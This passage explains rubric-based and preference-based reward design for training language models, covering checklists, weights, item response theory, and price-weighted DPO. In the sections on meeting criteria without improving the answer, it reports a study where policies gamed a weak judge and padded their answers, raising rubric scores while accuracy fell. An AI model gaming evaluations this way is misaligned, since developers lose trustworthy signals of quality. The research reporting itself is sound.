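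Suppose again that a rater passes an answer if their impression of it (its quality plus a bell-shaped error) is above a cut-off. Yazdani and colleagues give a formula for how much the verdict reveals about quality. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown number. If $u$ is the distance between the answer's true quality and the cut-off, in standard deviations of the error, the verdict keeps this share of the information in the impression:

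$$\frac{\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,(1 - \Phi(u))}$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $u$, and $\Phi$ is again the share of the curve below $u$.

| Distance from the cut-off | Chance of the likelier verdict | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1% |

Raters' yes/no verdicts are most consistent when answers are far from the cut-off, but those verdicts are also the least informative about quality. If every answer is far above the cut-off, raters will agree almost perfectly, but their verdicts won't show which answer is best. A developer would need nearly eight independent verdicts to estimate the quality of an answer two standard deviations from the cut-off as precisely as from one rater's exact impression, but fewer than two for an answer right at the cut-off. Real scores are less informative than exact impressions,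 because raters round their impressions and differ in how high they score on average and how widely they spread their scores.

A checklist recovers some of the lost detail by using several cut-offs at different levels. But many criteria don't separate the responses a developer wants to rank. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, all the responses to a prompt got the same verdict on between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the subject and the model. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every response's total score, so it doesn't affect their order.

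*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) similarly describes yes/no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and written criticism as expressive but hard to turn into a number. It places scales with a description of each level between the two. A developer could use such a scale for a criterion that has degrees, such as how clearly an answer explains a risk, and keep yes/no questions for facts.

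### Weights and equal totals

Adding up verdicts also hides differences between answers. Seven equally weighted criteria can produce 128 patterns of verdicts but only eight totals. If all five criteria in the ibuprofen rubric had the same weight, answers A and B would each get 0.40, although the only verdict they share is that both fail to mention the effect on blood pressure.

Unequal weights break such ties, but two sets of weights that both seem reasonable can produce different winners. Answer B wins under the original rubric. If the developer instead decides that explaining the safety of short-term use is essential and that advising the user to see a doctor is optional, answer A wins by 0.37 to 0.34.

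Overlapping criteria can also give one consideration more weight than anyone intended. Gunjal and colleagues give an example rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The full calculated amount is 780 units, but the reference answer recommends giving only 150 in the first four hours. Four separate criteria cover the lower dose, the reason for it, the calculation followed by the adjusted dose, and the danger of correcting the acidity too quickly. A response that overlooks the need for caution could lose points on all four.

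Carefully chosen weights may not matter much in practice. When Gunjal and colleagues labelled criteria as "essential", "important" and so on, the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench, and a model trained without the labels scored 38.8%. That difference may be chance, since what appears to be the same set-up with labels scored 35.9% in their other comparison. A model trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%.

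### Marking criteria like exam questions

Yazdani and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with item response theory, the family of exam models that can also estimate raters' severity. Here the criteria are the exam questions. The probability that a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j = \Phi(a_j(z - b_j))$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the criterion separates better responses from worse ones. A small network, updated throughout training, predicts both from the text of the question and the criterion. The reward is the quality that best explains a response's pattern of verdicts, assuming quality follows a bell curve.

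Suppose a rubric has an easy criterion with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 2, both with discrimination 1. If quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a response that passes only the easy criterion gets a reward of 0.43, and one that passes only the hard criterion gets 0.62. An equally weighted sum would give both responses the same reward.

It isn't obvious that the second response deserves a higher score. Passing a hard criterion while failing an easy one could mean that the response is unusually good or that the judge made a mistake. The order also depends on which curve is used. With the logistic curve that Rasch models use, the two responses would tie.

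The method also changes what a weight means. Developers weight a criterion by how much it matters, whereas item response theory weights it by how informative its verdict is about overall quality. A criterion requiring a vital safety warning would have little influence if good and bad responses omitted the warning equally often. The researchers limit their method to rubrics in which all criteria reflect one shared quality, and suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need to represent several qualities.

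They trained three models with GRPO and measured the share of criteria that responses met, averaged over four sets of questions. For Qwen3.5-4B, the share was 71.0% before training, 73.4% after training on the ordinary weighted sum and 75.1% after training with item response theory. For the other two models, item response theory scored 0.2 points lower and 0.1 points higher than the weighted sum. Each result comes from one training run, so the 1.7-point gain for Qwen3.5-4B needs confirmation. The gain does count in the method's favour, because the measure is very close to the one that training on the weighted sum is meant to increase.

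To test how robust each method is to errors, the researchers deliberately changed some verdicts and measured how much the GRPO advantages changed. Item response theory did better than an unweighted share of criteria met when the errors affected only some criteria. The unweighted share did slightly better when errors were spread evenly over all criteria, or when the judge was lenient towards long responses.

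The clearest benefit may be that less judging is needed. The model can predict which criteria will reveal most about the current responses, so the judge can skip the rest. A model trained with only half the criteria judged came within 0.1 points of one trained on the ordinary sum of all the criteria. This cut requests to the judge by 49% on the medical and science questions.

### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

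A policy can score higher on a rubric without giving better answers, either by finding responses that the judge wrongly passes or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to judge the criteria. Three leading models from different companies then checked the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the Qwen model had newly passed according to its judge were rejected by all three checkers.

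| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the later progress was false. The medical model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while that judge's rewards kept rising. With the stronger judge, the score reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in much the same way.

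The mistaken passes were of three kinds, each making up about a third of the total. In the first, the response met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might pass a response for correctly calculating 780 units of bicarbonate, although the criterion also requires the lower, safer dose. In the second, the judge credited something the response only implied, and in the third, it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, though the weaker one made about seven times as many of these mistakes. Splitting compound criteria into separate questions should prevent some of these mistakes.

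Developers may not be able to afford three leading models to check every verdict, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write responses while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy improves. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the checkers' scores peaked, so a developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

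### A better rubric score and a worse answer

Even a judge that applies the criteria correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three leading models compare the answers of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with those of the original model. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't see it.

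In the second case, the models gave each answer scores from 1 to 7, with descriptions of several points on the scale. The table shows the average scores on questions like those used in training, and on HealthBench:

| Quality | Before training | After training | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
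| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The answers became more complete but less accurate, and on the first set of questions they were nearly three times as long. Numerical ratings on a scale with described points showed a decline that the yes/no criteria did not.

The researchers think the rubrics put too much weight on what a response includes. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was on criteria that reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer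 should contain than all the ways it could be wrong or padded. Nobody trained a policy on a more balanced rubric to test whether that would prevent the decline.

The size of the decline is uncertain. The models that scored without a rubric were instructed to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several errors, which puts the trained policy at a disadvantage. No people compared the answers. But the pattern was the same for all three models, and a bias against long answers doesn't fully explain the fall in factual correctness.

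In this study, the score on HealthBench's own criteria rose from 21.2% to 30.8% while overall quality fell slightly. The 12-point gain that Gunjal and colleagues obtained on HealthBench therefore doesn't prove that their model's answers improved overall.

### What comparisons can't reveal

Comparisons don't require anyone to list the qualities of a good answer, but they don't record how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the best model if it learns only which of two responses to each prompt is better.

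Their proof needs only two prompts. Suppose a developer can train either of two models. Model 1 gives the better answer about ibuprofen, and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on both comparisons but value the improvements differently:

| | Ibuprofen question | Birthday poem |
|---|---|---|
| Better response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Value of the improvement to developer X | 10 | 1 |
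| Value of the improvement to developer Y | 1 | 10 |

Developer X should choose model 1 and developer Y should choose model 2. But both would record the same comparisons, so any training method that uses only this data has to choose the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind or using a better loss function doesn't help. While Wang and Shah's theorem shows that scores can help identify the better of two answers, this one concerns how much the difference between answers matters.

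The problem arises only if improving one response means giving up an improvement elsewhere. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking the loss on each of 100 test examples while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began.

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss does estimate the size of the gap between two responses as well as their order, but the size depends on how often people choose each response. Nearly everyone prefers a poem without an obvious spelling mistake to the same poem with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The two pairs would get similar gaps in reward, although the second difference matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, which makes it impossible to measure how often people would choose each response.

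Yes/no labels also don't show how serious a failure is. "Unacceptable" could describe a dull poem or a dangerous drug dose. Scores from 1 to 7 avoid this problem only if a one-point improvement is worth the same on every prompt, and raters seldom consider whether it is. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" help, but two improvements both labeled "much better" can still differ greatly in importance.

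The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't prove that developers need numbers. A developer could also make comparisons across prompts, such as whether fixing the ibuprofen answer matters more than improving the poem. One such question would distinguish developer X from developer Y. But with thousands of prompts, a developer would need many of these questions to work out how much each improvement matters.

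### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers, some of them students and some freelancers, to choose the better of two responses and give the most they would pay to get it over the other. The labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from a public Anthropic dataset. Choosing and giving an amount took them about 6–10% longer than choosing alone. For some pairs, they valued the difference relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

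Dollars were the least consistent scale in the punitive damages experiment, where jurors had to choose an amount for a whole case. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers instead put a dollar value on the difference between two responses they could see, so a habit of overrating every response would cancel out.

The researchers also divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. If one labeller gives three improvements $1, $2 and $10, and another gives them $0.10, $0.20 and $1, the two labellers' adjusted values are identical. This removes the main problem in the jury experiment, which was that each person chose their own unit.

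However, dividing by the standard deviation assumes, as standardised scores do, that every labeller received equally important pairs. With five people and thousands of pairs each, that is reasonable if the researchers assigned the pairs at random. A few very large amounts can also inflate a labeller's standard deviation and shrink all their other values.

It isn't clear whether the labellers had a fixed budget, which would have given them another reason to be consistent, because spending more on one improvement would leave less for the rest. The researchers' overview describes a total budget across all prompts, but their conclusion lists a fixed budget as an idea for future work. The labellers also paid no real money, though the researchers cite economic studies in which stated and actual payments were fairly similar.

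### What training on the prices achieved

To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO loss. If $w$ is the adjusted value of getting response A instead of response B, and $h$ again measures how much likelier the policy has become to give a response, the new loss is

$$\left(\beta(h_A - h_B) - w\right)^2$$

A more valuable improvement now moves the policy further towards the better response. Ordinary DPO would treat every pair as equally important.

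The first test used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which whole model they preferred. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, amounts were right 91.7% of the time and comparisons 33.3%. Both counted as right if the labeller had no preference. This is the most direct support for collecting amounts, but the labellers chose between the models just after pricing the three improvements, so they may partly have added up their own prices.

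A second test used a reward model in place of people. Training on the exact differences between its rewards gave the policy an average reward 50% higher than training only on which response had the higher reward. This shows that magnitudes are useful when they are free of error, though the prices people give do contain error.

The third test used the human judgements to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

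| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the amounts people gave | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match the theory's prediction. Training on amounts barely changed how many pairs were ranked correctly, but it improved accuracy on the important pairs and reduced it on style. The paper describes the result in the last row as almost 55% more wins, which is a gain of 2.1 percentage points.

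These results are weak evidence, though, because both models ranked new pairs little better than chance. The results also changed a lot with the setting $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model trained on amounts ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and the other model 50.0%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, both ranked only 34.0% correctly.

We also don't know how closely people agree on the prices. Only one labeller judged each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the labellers' "congruence" was about 67%, but the researchers don't say whether this refers to the choices or the prices. They didn't ask anyone to price the same improvement again on another day.

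They also did not compare prices with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", which are a simpler way to record strength of preference. NVIDIA's reward model improved when the researchers gave "much better" labels more weight than "slightly better" ones. A price can separate two improvements that are both "much better", but nobody has tested whether people set prices consistently enough for this extra detail to produce a better model.
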